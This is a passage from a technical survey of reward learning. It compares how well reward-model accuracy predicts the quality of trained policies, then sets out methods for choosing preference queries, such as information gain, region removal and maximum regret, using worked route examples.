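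The Spearman correlation with accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. It was 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which Wen and colleagues ran without a KL penalty. They call the relationship weak, though both correlations are fairly high. Their stronger point is that reward models with similar accuracy often led to policies of very different quality.

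To see what one might expect, they assumed that the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. They solved the resulting equations numerically, but there is also a simple formula. If the accuracy is a, each unit of learned reward gained by selecting better-scoring responses brings on average

sin²(π(a − ½))

units of true reward. An accuracy of 90% makes about 90% of the gain real, 75% makes half of it real, and 65% only 21%. Real reward models departed from this pattern. With one model in the role of the true reward, selecting harder hardly ever lowered the true score. With another, it lowered the score for almost all the copies, including some of similar accuracy. Independent noise cannot produce such a fall, so some errors must have become more common among the highest-scoring responses.

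The choice of comparisons in the test also matters. For PPO, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the test compared a very good response with a middling one. For best-of-n, which changes behaviour less, comparing a middling response with a poor one worked better. In each case, the useful test used responses close to those the optimised policy will produce. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO.

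Later work finds a similar gap between best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores strongly predict best-of-n results, but that reinforcement learning results also depend on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of language models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models follow individual preferences, reports that its rankings correlate with best-of-n and PPO results more strongly than those of earlier benchmarks.

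*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Two of these, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%). When each was used to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both cases. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests.

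RRM-32B made the right choice for a bad reason more often than Qwen3-14B did, for example by preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, this happened in 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Lai and colleagues therefore count a choice as correct only if the model's stated reason also matches a reference explanation. This stricter score had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

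The difference depends heavily on a single reward model. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six on the HelpSteer3 benchmark give a correlation with policy performance of 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The stricter score is still valuable because it predicted the one collapse, which accuracy did not. But with so few reward models, two of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give good reasons, 0.96 is probably too optimistic for reward models in general. The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches.

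### Errors that training never exploits

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors have no effect on training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number for each response, called its logit, and the response's probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. Training changes the logit of a response y at the rate

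π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is its current probability, r(y) its learned reward and V the policy's average learned reward. The logit of a response that scores below V therefore falls. Such a response generally does not gain probability, so it usually doesn't matter if its score is wrong. An error on a very improbable response also has little effect at first. This protection is temporary, because the longer the training, the less probable the response must be for their guarantee to hold.

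Some errors in a reward model help the policy reach the best response. Suppose that the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.001, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.1, and all others have reward −1. Then the expected reward V is −0.82, and the logit of the mediocre response grows 89 times as fast as that of the best one. If there are many poor responses, the best one loses probability at first. The policy can stay on the mediocre response for a very long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. The earlier comparisons of optimal policies do not account for this, because they assume that the machine finds the optimum for whatever reward function it has.

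Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a language model to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead it to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both could teach it both, though in some cases partial rewards worked better.

They then adjusted accuracy so that it ignores a wrong ranking if the dispreferred responses score below the policy's average learned reward. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using another reward model as the true reward. The adjusted measure usually predicted the resulting improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

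| Study | Measure | Correlation with the policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.61 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy with matching reasons | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Shang and colleagues | Adjusted accuracy | Below 0.4 |

Wen and colleagues' higher figure for accuracy may reflect how they made their reward models, which differed mainly in the share of randomly flipped labels. Flipping labels at random adds one kind of noise. The other two studies compared reward models with different origins, which can make the same number of errors in very different places.

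### An advantage function mistaken for a reward

A learned function can also differ greatly from the reward function and still lead to the right behaviour. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, consider how people compare short segments of behaviour. The standard model assumes that people add up the reward in each segment. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until an agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both earn −2, so the model predicts indifference, but most people would prefer the steps towards the goal.

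Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far each decision falls short of the best one. The optimal advantage expresses this:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s),

where V*(s) is the best value attainable from state s. The best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action a negative one. In the example, a step towards the goal has an advantage of 0, waiting has −1 and a step away has −2. If people compare segments in this way, an algorithm built on the standard model learns A* but treats it as the reward.

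With a perfect estimate, this mistake does no harm. The highest reward in every state is then 0, so no policy can earn more than 0 in total. A policy earns exactly 0 by always taking actions with advantage 0, which are the optimal actions under the true reward function. Learning can even become easier, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 small decision problems, a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when trained on the learned advantage than when trained on the true reward.

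Estimation errors can spoil this result. Adding a constant to every step does not change comparisons between segments of equal length, so these comparisons cannot determine the constant. Suppose the estimate is 1.5 too high everywhere, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and waiting earns 0.5. A machine that takes the action with the highest estimate still walks to the goal, but one that maximises the undiscounted total waits forever, collecting 0.5 at every step. If the estimate is too low, a machine may end a task that it should continue.

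Knox and colleagues used this to predict which of the two ways of using the estimate would do better, by checking whether the agent could earn a positive total by returning to the same state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs in small grids, and the prediction was right in 73 of those. When the comparisons also included steps after the end of the task, with a reward of 0, the highest value in each state moved closer to 0, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

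The problem mostly does not arise in language models because developers usually treat each reply as a separate decision and train the policy to produce the highest-scoring one. This ignores a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation if the scores are rewards, but it is correct if they are advantages, which already include that effect. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the method works so well despite its doubtful model of human preferences. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which uses demonstrations to train a network to tell an expert's actions from a machine's, also learns the optimal advantage.

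An advantage function is a poor substitute for the reward when the environment changes. Suppose the shortest way to the goal crosses a bridge, so stepping onto the bridge has an advantage of 0 and every detour has a negative advantage. If the bridge closes, an agent with the true reward function can plan again and take a detour. An agent that treats the old advantages as rewards still receives 0 for each attempt to step onto the bridge and a negative reward for turning away, so it stays at the closed bridge.

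## Questions that reduce uncertainty about weights or about regions

An answer to a preference query carries at most one bit of information, and people will answer only a limited number of queries, so a learner should choose them carefully. It can choose questions that reduce its uncertainty about the weights or about which behaviour is optimal. Very different weights can have the same optimal behaviour, so these two aims sometimes require different questions.

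### How an answer changes the belief about the weights

An answer given without error rules out all the weights on one side of the hyperplane where the two trajectories tie:

w · ψ = 0, with ψ = φ(A) − φ(B).

For the three routes, each hyperplane is a single value of w: 0.375 for Safe and Middle, 0.5 for Safe and Fast, and 0.667 for Middle and Fast.

If the person follows the Boltzmann model, an answer makes one side less probable without ruling it out. Suppose the machine starts with all values of w between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the traveller says that Safe is better than Middle. With β = 1, the probability that w is below 0.375 rises from 37.5% to 77%. With β = 10, it rises to 98%.

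After several answers, no simple formula describes the distribution, so the machine draws samples from it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, keep the length of w at 1 or less. To speed up sampling, they replace the Boltzmann probability of the chosen answer with min(1, exp(w · ψ)), where ψ points towards the chosen option.

### Volume removal

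Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed choosing the question that removes the most volume from the distribution over weights. To find the volume that an answer q to a question Q removes, multiply the probability of each w by P(q | Q, w), the probability that a person with those weights gives this answer, and do not rescale the result. The total that remains is

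P(q | Q) = E[P(q | Q, w)],

averaged over the current distribution of w. This is also the machine's predicted probability of the answer. The answer therefore removes 1 − P(q | Q).

As Bıyık and Sadigh set it out, the original rule looks at the answer that removes less and picks the question for which that amount is largest:

max over Q of min over q of [1 − P(q | Q)].

A later version averages over the answers instead, which gives

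max over Q of [1 − Σ P(q | Q)²].

With two options, both versions favour questions for which the machine assigns each answer a probability of one half. This seems sensible, because an answer the machine can already predict would give it little information.

An answer can be unpredictable because the person has no reason to choose either option. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical trajectories is a global optimum of volume removal. The person picks each copy half the time, whatever the weights, so the question gets the highest possible score even though the answer reveals nothing. Nearly identical options cause the same problem. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate and starts with all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely. It asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

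Volume removal has nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation being hard, so that the search usually stops at a local optimum, which can be a better question than the global one.

Bıyık and Sadigh also state a guarantee for choosing one question at a time. If the machine asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best adaptive strategy, it removes at least 1 − ε of the volume that the strategy removes. For 90%, that means 2.3 times as many questions. But a machine that asked ten times about two copies of Safe would remove 99.9% of the volume and learn nothing. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) therefore concludes that the guarantee implies little about learning, because it concerns an unnormalized distribution.

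### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the largest expected drop in entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With H for entropy, the information gain is

I(w; q | Q) = H(w) − E[H(w | q, Q)],

and an identity from information theory turns this into

I(w; q | Q) = H(q | Q) − E[H(q | w, Q)].

The first term is the machine's uncertainty about the answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the machine knew the weights, which comes from the person's own indecision. A good question is therefore hard for the machine to predict but easy for the person to answer. With M samples of w, the machine can estimate the gain as

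(1/M) Σ_q Σ_w P(q | Q, w) log₂ [M · P(q | Q, w) / Σ_w′ P(q | Q, w′)],

which takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The table compares four questions for a traveller with β = 1 when every w between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The last column comes from unrounded figures.

| Question | Predicted answers | Volume removed | Machine's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
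|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or Fast | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Safe or Middle | 38%, 62% | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Middle or Fast | 65%, 35% | 0.46 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Safe or a copy of Safe | 50%, 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Volume removal rates the useless last question as highly as the first. Information gain puts it at the bottom.

Another remedy is to let people answer that the options are about equal. In Bıyık and colleagues' model, with their setting, a person shown two identical trajectories gives this answer 46% of the time and picks each copy 27% of the time. Asking about identical trajectories is then no longer optimal for volume removal, although it still removes 0.64 out of a possible 0.67. In four simulated tasks with 100 random weight vectors, the extra answer helped volume removal, but information gain still aligned the estimated weights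 with the true ones faster.

Bıyık and colleagues also tested both methods on people, 15 in simulations and 12 with a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. People found the information gain questions easier and, in the two simulated tasks, preferred the behaviour that resulted from their answers to them. So a criterion defined on weights can improve behaviour, at least compared with one that leads to some questions nobody can answer.

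The 2019 paper gave information gain a guarantee like the one for volume removal, but *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* withdraws that guarantee. The original proof used submodularity, which means roughly that a question adds less the more questions come before it. When a machine picks each question based on earlier answers, the proof requires adaptive submodularity, a stronger property that information gain lacks.

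### Answers that change nothing the machine does

Neither formula contains the optimal trajectory, τ*(w), so a machine can calculate both scores without running its planner. Wilde and colleagues' paper on maximum regret and *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) both object to this omission.

1. The purpose of learning the weights is good behaviour.
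2. Many different weights give the same optimal behaviour.
3. Some answers therefore narrow down the weights without changing what the machine does.
4. A criterion that scores questions by what they reveal about the weights gives full credit for such answers, so a machine that follows it can waste a person's time.

Suppose a traveller who never errs has said that Middle is better than both Safe and Fast. Then w lies between 0.375 and 0.667, so Middle is the best route and no further answer can change that. The answers so far don't show whether the traveller prefers Safe or Fast, which depends on whether w is below 0.5. If all the remaining values of w are equally likely, asking this question has an information gain of 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit for a question with two answers.

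A stopping rule does not solve the problem if it also measures a question's value by information gain. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for asking from each question's information gain and stop when even the best question has a negative total. If the penalty is less than 0.99 bits, their rule would have the machine ask about Safe and Fast, although the answer is worth nothing for this journey.

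The waste can start with the first question. For a traveller who never errs, asking about Safe and Fast gains 1 bit, and asking about Safe and Middle gains 0.95. A machine that maximises information gain therefore asks about Safe and Fast first, and it always needs a second question to settle the route. If it asked about Safe and Middle first, it could stop whenever the answer was Safe, and it would need 1.625 questions on average.

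The natural reply is that the machine will have other journeys to plan. If Middle closes, for example, the answer that seemed wasted determines which route the machine should take.

This reply weakens the step from the third premise to the fourth, because an answer that has no effect now may have one later. But it does not justify valuing all information about the weights equally. Each further bit roughly halves the error in w. When the error is small, the average loss tends to shrink with its square, so each bit reduces the loss by much less than the one before, even though every bit counts equally towards information gain.

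Ellis and colleagues add that some weights matter for only a few trajectories. Information gain counts uncertainty about these weights as much as uncertainty about weights that affect almost every choice. It also does not account for where the machine will be used, for example when people compare simulated movements but a real robot will carry out the task. The possibility of new tasks is a good reason to learn more than today's best route, but which weights are worth extra questions depends on which tasks are likely.

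### A probability for each region

In their earlier paper on equivalence regions, Wilde and colleagues ask about the best path directly. They give each equivalence region Ω a probability and update it after every answer. Let p be the probability, above one half, that the person answers correctly. The probability that the person prefers path i to path j, if the true weights are in Ω, is taken to be

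- p if path i is better for all weights in Ω,
- 1 − p if path j is better for all weights in Ω,
- 1/2 if the hyperplane splits Ω.

Suppose p = 0.9 and the three routes start with equal probabilities. If the traveller prefers Safe to Middle, the probabilities become 82% for Safe and 9% each for Middle and Fast. If the traveller prefers Safe to Fast, they become 60% for Safe, 33% for Middle and 7% for Fast. The second answer leaves more doubt because Safe and Fast tie at 0.5, which lies inside Middle's region.

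Each question pairs the current path, which the person chose last, with another path. The robot can follow the current path while the person answers questions at their convenience. The greedy step chooses the other path by finding the candidate with the largest expected fall in total probability. For each candidate, it multiplies the regions' probabilities by the three values above, without rescaling, and calculates how much their total is expected to fall.

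Because the total is not rescaled, this step has part of the same weakness as volume removal. A split region loses half its probability whatever the answer is, and that loss raises the score. If the current path is Safe and we weight the answers by their predicted probabilities, asking about Fast removes 0.50 and asking about Middle removes 0.46, so the greedy step asks about Fast. But asking about Fast gives only 0.35 bits of information about which region is the true one, while asking about Middle would give 0.48. The chosen question still always gives some information, because each of the two paths being compared is optimal in some region and better than the other throughout that region.

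### Convergence and the need for sampling

Wilde and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the true region in the long run. The simplest case has two paths and one question, which the machine asks n times. If the person answers correctly k times, the probability of the true region is

1 / (1 + [p/(1 − p)]^(n − 2k)).

If a person is right more than half the time, n − 2k eventually decreases without bound, so the probability approaches 1. With p = 0.9, seven correct answers out of ten give a probability of 99.98%. The probability still approaches 1 if the machine's value of p is wrong, as long as that value is above one half.

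With more regions, the proof requires the machine to keep comparing the best path with others, so that evidence against every wrong region accumulates without limit. Wilde and colleagues show that the greedy step does this. Each answer halves the probability of a region it gives no information about, and reduces the probability of a region it contradicts by more than half. A neglected region's relative probability therefore grows until the machine asks about it. They give no bound on how long this takes.

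The proof also assumes a complete list of regions, whereas in practice the machine has only those it found by sampling. If the sample misses the person's region, the machine cannot identify it, however many answers the person gives.

Another weakness of the value 1/2 is that it ignores where the weights may lie within a split region. Suppose a traveller with w = 0.39, whose best route is Middle, says five times that Safe is better than Fast. The region model then gives Safe a probability of 95%. But the answers only show that w is probably below 0.5, and 43% of Middle's region is also below 0.5. If we account for this and treat all weights within a region as equally likely at first, Safe's probability is only 70%. Repeating a question that splits the true region can therefore lead the region model to give the wrong route a high probability.

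### Simulations with traffic rules

To compare region removal with volume removal, Wilde and colleagues used the industrial site described earlier, with three sets of traffic rules that users had drawn up. They combined each set with two journeys and three random choices of true weights, and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 180 trials of up to 30 questions each. The simulated people followed a Boltzmann model, with β set so that about 90% of answers were correct.

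Region removal converged on the true region in 70% of trials, and volume removal in 40%. The median probability of the true region passed 0.5 at question 17 and 0.9 after question 21 with region removal, but was still below 0.2 after 30 questions with volume removal. Most trials ended either with near certainty or with little progress, because the algorithm learned quickly once it had shown the best path but sometimes took a long time to show it.

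In a second experiment, the simulated people erred at a fixed rate, however similar the paths were. When the error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, region removal converged in 42% of trials and volume removal in 20%. By contrast, the results hardly changed when the assumed accuracy p was 0.1 too high or too low.

Wilde and colleagues attribute the advantage to the very unequal sizes of the regions. A few large regions can hold most of the volume, so volume removal often selects questions that cut through these regions but barely change the regions' probabilities.

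The comparison favours region removal because success means a high probability for the true region, which the method is designed to produce. Volume removal also had to choose from the sampled paths and include the current one, which its inventors did not require. The experiment doesn't measure regret, so some of the failed trials may have ended with a path almost as good as the best. It also leaves out information gain, which appeared later the same year. The results show that regions are a better target than volume for identifying the best path on this site, but not that they are better than every criterion based on weights.

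### When a question splits almost every region

Sometimes no available question can rule out more than a few regions. Suppose a robot can inspect one of 50 sites and the person gives each site its own weight, so the best choice is the site with the largest weight. Asking the person to compare two sites reveals only which has the larger weight. The answer rules out one site and splits the regions of the 48 sites not compared, because any of them could still have the largest weight. Even if the person never errs, the robot needs 49 questions. If each answer could rule out half the sites, it would need only six.

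The weights of the traffic rules are similarly local, which may be one reason some trials made so little progress. Wilde and colleagues observe that learning is slow when most of the hyperplanes cut through the true region. In their paper on maximum regret, they cite slow convergence as a drawback of region removal and choose questions by regret instead.

Region removal also treats all mistakes alike. Two neighbouring regions may have paths that a person can hardly tell apart, but region removal continues until the answers separate the two regions. For a traveller with w = 0.374, deciding between Safe and Middle takes many answers, because even with β = 10 this traveller picks Safe only 52% of the time. Choosing the wrong path would lower the traveller's reward by only 0.008.

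### Information gain in a smaller space of parameters

Recent methods still use information gain but apply it to fewer unknowns. One reason is that computing information gain requires samples from the distribution over reward parameters, and a neural network has far too many parameters for the usual sampling methods. A Gaussian distribution over 5,000 parameters, for instance, has a covariance matrix with 25 million entries.

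Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, therefore describe the network's parameters θ with a much shorter list z of 200 numbers:

θ = Az + θ₀.

They first train the network on a small set of answers. Training ends at the parameters θ₀, and the main directions in which the parameters moved form the matrix A. The machine then keeps a Gaussian distribution over z only, whose covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. After each answer, it updates this distribution with an extended Kalman filter, which approximates the Boltzmann model as linear near the current estimate. To choose the next question, it samples values of z, turns each into a network and calculates the information gain.

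Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks with 60 questions each. The method predicted held-out answers at least as well as four alternatives. It was also about five times as fast as training an ensemble of networks, mainly because it learns from each new answer once, while the alternatives retrain on all earlier answers.

Policies trained on the learned rewards performed about equally well for all the methods, and as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true rewards. Better predictions of people's answers therefore did not clearly improve behaviour. This may be because the remaining errors in the reward seldom affect the best policy. Another possible reason is that all the policies learned from the same recorded data, which limited what any of them could do.

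The smaller space makes information gain practical to compute but does not make the questions more relevant to behaviour. It is built from the directions in which the parameters moved early in training, and some of these may have no effect on the best policy. A single Gaussian also suits one person better than a group whose preferences conflict. Zhou and Biyik did not test the method on the very large reward models used for language models.

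### Questions about features that demonstrations left open

A machine often has demonstrations before it asks its first question. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* uses them to form the initial distribution over w, and proves that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. But people who demonstrate a task can't attend to everything. Someone guiding a robot arm that holds a cup of coffee may keep the cup well away from a laptop but forget to keep it away from a person. The machine then infers that distance from people hardly matters, and it has to use its first questions to correct this mistake.

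*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the initial distribution instead. It uses an existing method to divide the features into those the machine learned well from the demonstrations, those the demonstrations left underspecified and those irrelevant to the task. The machine keeps what it learned about the first group. It discards what it inferred about the underspecified features and treats all their weights as equally plausible, and it assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Nearly all the uncertainty then concerns the underspecified features, so ordinary information gain selects trajectories that differ in them.

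Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm in two scenes, with one or two features left underspecified. They judged each estimate by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest, which measures behaviour rather than weights. This reward, averaged over 20 set-ups, was 13.0% higher than with standard information gain after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a set-up with two underspecified features.

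One of the alternatives kept the uncorrected distribution but chose questions only for their information about the underspecified weights. It recovered the true reward more slowly than the method that used the corrected distribution. Choosing questions this way is therefore not enough if the initial distribution is concentrated on the wrong weights.

The machine can also show people which features it is uncertain about and prompt them to concentrate on those. In a study with 12 people, the corrected distribution and these explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer. But in that study, Merker and colleagues supplied the correct division of features into well-taught and underspecified. In the simulations, the machine sometimes classed a well-taught feature as underspecified and discarded good information.

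Too many explanations can also reduce performance. In simulations with only one underspecified feature, performance rose at first and then fell. People who consider only the distance to a person reveal that this distance matters, but not how much of it they would give up to protect the laptop. As their answers accumulate, the estimated weight on that feature grows, and the other weights shrink because the weight vector has a fixed maximum length.

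A feature whose weight is uncertain may not affect the best behaviour either. If every route has the same toll, learning how much a traveller minds tolls does not change which route is best.

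## Questions that reduce regret or errors that matter in use

A machine can choose its questions by how much regret the answers might prevent, or by how much they might reduce some other error that matters where it will act. This helps it avoid questions whose answers cannot change the best route, such as those about a toll that every route shares.

### Asking about the worst possible mistake

Wilde and colleagues, in their paper on maximum regret, look for the most costly mistake the machine could still make and ask about the two paths involved. Let A be the best path for the weights w and B the best path for w′. With c(A, w′) for the cost of A under the weights w′, the regret of A under w′ is the ratio

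r(w, w′) = c(A, w′) / c(B, w′).

This ratio is 1 if a person with weights w′ loses nothing by taking A, and 2 if A has twice the cost of B for them. Either weight vector could be right, so Wilde and colleagues add the ratio for the opposite mistake to get the symmetric regret, r(w, w′) + r(w′, w). Among the weights that fit the answers so far, the machine finds the pair with the highest symmetric regret and presents A and B for the person to choose between.

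Ellis and colleagues write the same rule with differences instead of ratios. The score of a pair is then the sum of the two regrets, which equals (w − w′) · (φ(A) − φ(B)), the difference in weights times the difference in behaviour. The score is therefore zero when two weight vectors have the same best path and close to zero when they lie just on either side of a boundary.

For the three routes, the scores before any answer are as follows.

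| Question | Values of w with the highest score | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or Fast | 0 and 1 | 12.5 | 14 |
| Safe or Middle | 0 and 0.667 | 5.58 | 5.33 |
| Middle or Fast | 0.375 and 1 | 3.44 | 3.75 |

The machine therefore asks about Safe and Fast first. If the traveller prefers Safe, it next asks about Safe and Middle. If the traveller prefers Fast, it next asks about Middle and Fast. The second answer settles the route, provided the traveller never errs. Once all the remaining weights lie in one equivalence region, every pair has a difference score of zero and the machine can stop. It would never ask a traveller to compare Safe with Fast when Middle must be their best route, whereas a machine that chooses questions by information gain can.

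### The algorithm with imperfect answers

To allow for wrong answers, Wilde and colleagues multiply the symmetric regret of each pair of weight vectors by the probabilities of both vectors given the answers so far. They assume that each answer is correct with a fixed probability p. After each answer, they multiply the probability of a weight vector by p if the vector agrees with the answer and by 1 − p if it doesn't, then rescale the probabilities.

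Suppose p = 0.85 and the traveller has preferred Safe to Fast. In difference form, asking about Safe and Middle scores 0.85² × 4 = 2.89, where 4 is the highest sum of regrets for values of w up to 0.5. Repeating the first question scores only 0.85 × 0.15 × 14 = 1.79, so the machine asks about Safe and Middle next. If p were below 0.78, it would repeat the first question, because a wrong answer to that question could lead to such high regret.

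The full algorithm has these steps:

1. Start with an empty record of answers.
2. Draw a finite set of weight vectors at random within the allowed limits.
3. Find the pair of vectors with the highest symmetric regret, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Plan the best path for each of the two vectors.
5. Show both paths to the person and ask which is better.
6. Add the two paths to the record, with the chosen one first, and return to step 3 until the planned number of questions is reached.
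7. Average the weight vectors by their probabilities and return the best path for this average.

The published pseudocode swaps the two cases in step 6 and puts the rejected path first, contrary to the paper's convention. If the traveller in the example then prefers Middle to Safe, the average w is 0.48 and the machine takes Middle.

The random draw in step 2 avoids a hard optimisation problem. Searching all possible weights for the highest regret means maximising a product of two unknowns, the weights and the path's features, which can have many local maxima. However, the machine must run its planner for every sampled vector, unlike one that uses information gain, and it never shows a path that the sample missed.

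### Simulations of driving and navigation

Wilde and colleagues compared this method with the information gain method of Bıyık and colleagues in three simulated tasks, each repeated 200 times with ten questions per run. The simulated people followed the Boltzmann model, so the assumption of a fixed p was wrong, but the method still worked well. In the table, the path error is the relative regret of the learned path, and the last column gives the average probability that the simulated person chose the better path.

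| Task | Method | Path error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, four features | Information gain | About equal for both methods | 84% |
| | Maximum regret | | 94% |
| Driving, more features | Information gain | Median about 0.05 after ten questions | 92% |
| | Maximum regret | Mean and median near 0 after eight | 96% |
| Mobile robot, 19 weights | Information gain | Median 0 but mean about 0.15 after eight | 99% |
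| | Maximum regret | Near 0 in almost all runs after five | 99% |

In the driving task with four features, information gain ended with more accurate weights, but its paths were no better overall. Maximum regret produced better paths from the second question to the eighth, and information gain produced slightly better ones at the end. With more features, information gain started better but improved little after the sixth question. In the mobile robot task, neither method learned the weights well, but maximum regret still found the right path because each journey had only 5 to 32 candidate paths.

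In the driving tasks, maximum regret compared paths that were optimal for some sampled weights, while information gain chose from 500,000 pairs of random paths. Wilde and colleagues report that giving information gain the optimal paths did not change its results. In the robot task, information gain performed very poorly with random paths, so they gave it the same candidates as maximum regret. The difference in results therefore seems to come from how the methods choose questions rather than from the paths available to them.

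High regret also makes questions easier to answer, because the two paths differ greatly in cost for at least some people. A traveller with w = 0.5 would still have no preference between Safe and Fast, which both have a cost of 5. A random answer does little harm in this case, because Middle remains a candidate either way.

Five questions were enough for the robot to succeed on one journey. It might need new questions for the next, because path errors on different journeys in this task were uncorrelated.

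### Rewards known only within limits

The idea of choosing questions by worst-case regret is older than its use in robotics. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2009, assume that the machine knows only a lower and an upper limit for the reward of each action in each state. For a policy with occupancy measure d, the maximum regret is

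MR(d) = max over r and d′ of (r · d′ − r · d).

An imagined adversary chooses rewards r, within the known limits, and a rival policy d′ to maximise how much d′ outperforms the machine's policy. The machine chooses the policy that makes this maximum as small as possible. If the true rewards are within those limits, no other policy can outperform the machine's by more than that amount.

If w can be anything from 0 to 1, the maximum loss is 7 for Safe or Fast and 3 for Middle, so Middle is the single route with the lowest maximum loss. Taking Safe on one journey in eight and Middle on the rest reduces the maximum average loss to 2.625.

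Regan and Boutilier ask whether a particular reward is at least b, where b is the midpoint of the reward's current interval. To choose the reward, they multiply the width of each reward's interval by how often the machine's policy or the adversary's policy collects that reward, and pick the one with the largest product. Learning about a reward that neither policy collects would not reduce the maximum regret.

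In tests on 20 random decision problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the maximum regret fell to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, although the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Always asking about the widest interval reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original, but it reduced regret more slowly. The machine usually had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions and needed the remaining questions to prove that the policy was that good.

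In a second problem, about dividing computing resources between two servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 state-action pairs. When Regan and Boutilier instead chose policies by their worst-case reward and selected questions in the same way, the questions covered 68%.

These simulations assume correct answers. Each answer permanently moves a limit on the reward, so a single mistake can exclude the true reward. Computing the maximum regret exactly is feasible only for small problems, though a faster approximation had an average error well below 10%.

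*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes a similar rule, the current-solution strategy, for choices between options. The user compares the option with the smallest maximum regret to the option the adversary would choose. On the map, the first question is about Middle and Safe, because Middle does worst when w = 0 and Safe is the best route there. This order needs 1.625 questions on average, compared with two for maximum regret. The symmetric regret of 14 for Safe and Fast comes from travellers who care about only one of the two features, and the score ignores how many travellers an answer would settle.

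### Agreement between two guesses

Ellis and colleagues use averages instead of extremes. They let the designer choose a measure f(w, w′) of how well two reward functions agree for the intended use. Ideally, the machine would ask the question that most improves the expected agreement between its estimate and the person's true reward function. Since the true function is unknown, they replace it with a second random draw from the machine's probability distribution over reward functions. A good question is one whose answer makes two such draws likely to agree.

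For a question Q with possible answers q, the quantity to maximise is

Σ_q P(q | Q) · E[f(w, w′) | q],

where w and w′ are independent draws from the distribution after answer q. Calculated directly, this would require new samples for every answer to every candidate question. Bayes' rule avoids that. For each draw,

P(w | q) = P(w) · P(q | w) / P(q | Q).

Substituting this for both w and w′ puts P(q | Q) in the denominator twice, and the P(q | Q) at the front cancels one of them. The score becomes

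Σ_q E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w″)],

with all averages taken over the distribution before the question. The machine can therefore draw one set of weights, calculate f once for each pair and use the results for every candidate question.

Information gain is a special case. Set f equal to log P(w | q), the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer. As w′ no longer appears in f, the average of P(q | w′) equals P(q | Q) and cancels the denominator. What remains is

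Σ_q E[P(q | w) · log P(w | q)],

which is minus the expected entropy after the answer. The entropy before the question is the same for every question, so maximising this expression also maximises information gain. This choice of f ignores the second reward function altogether, so it is not really a measure of agreement.

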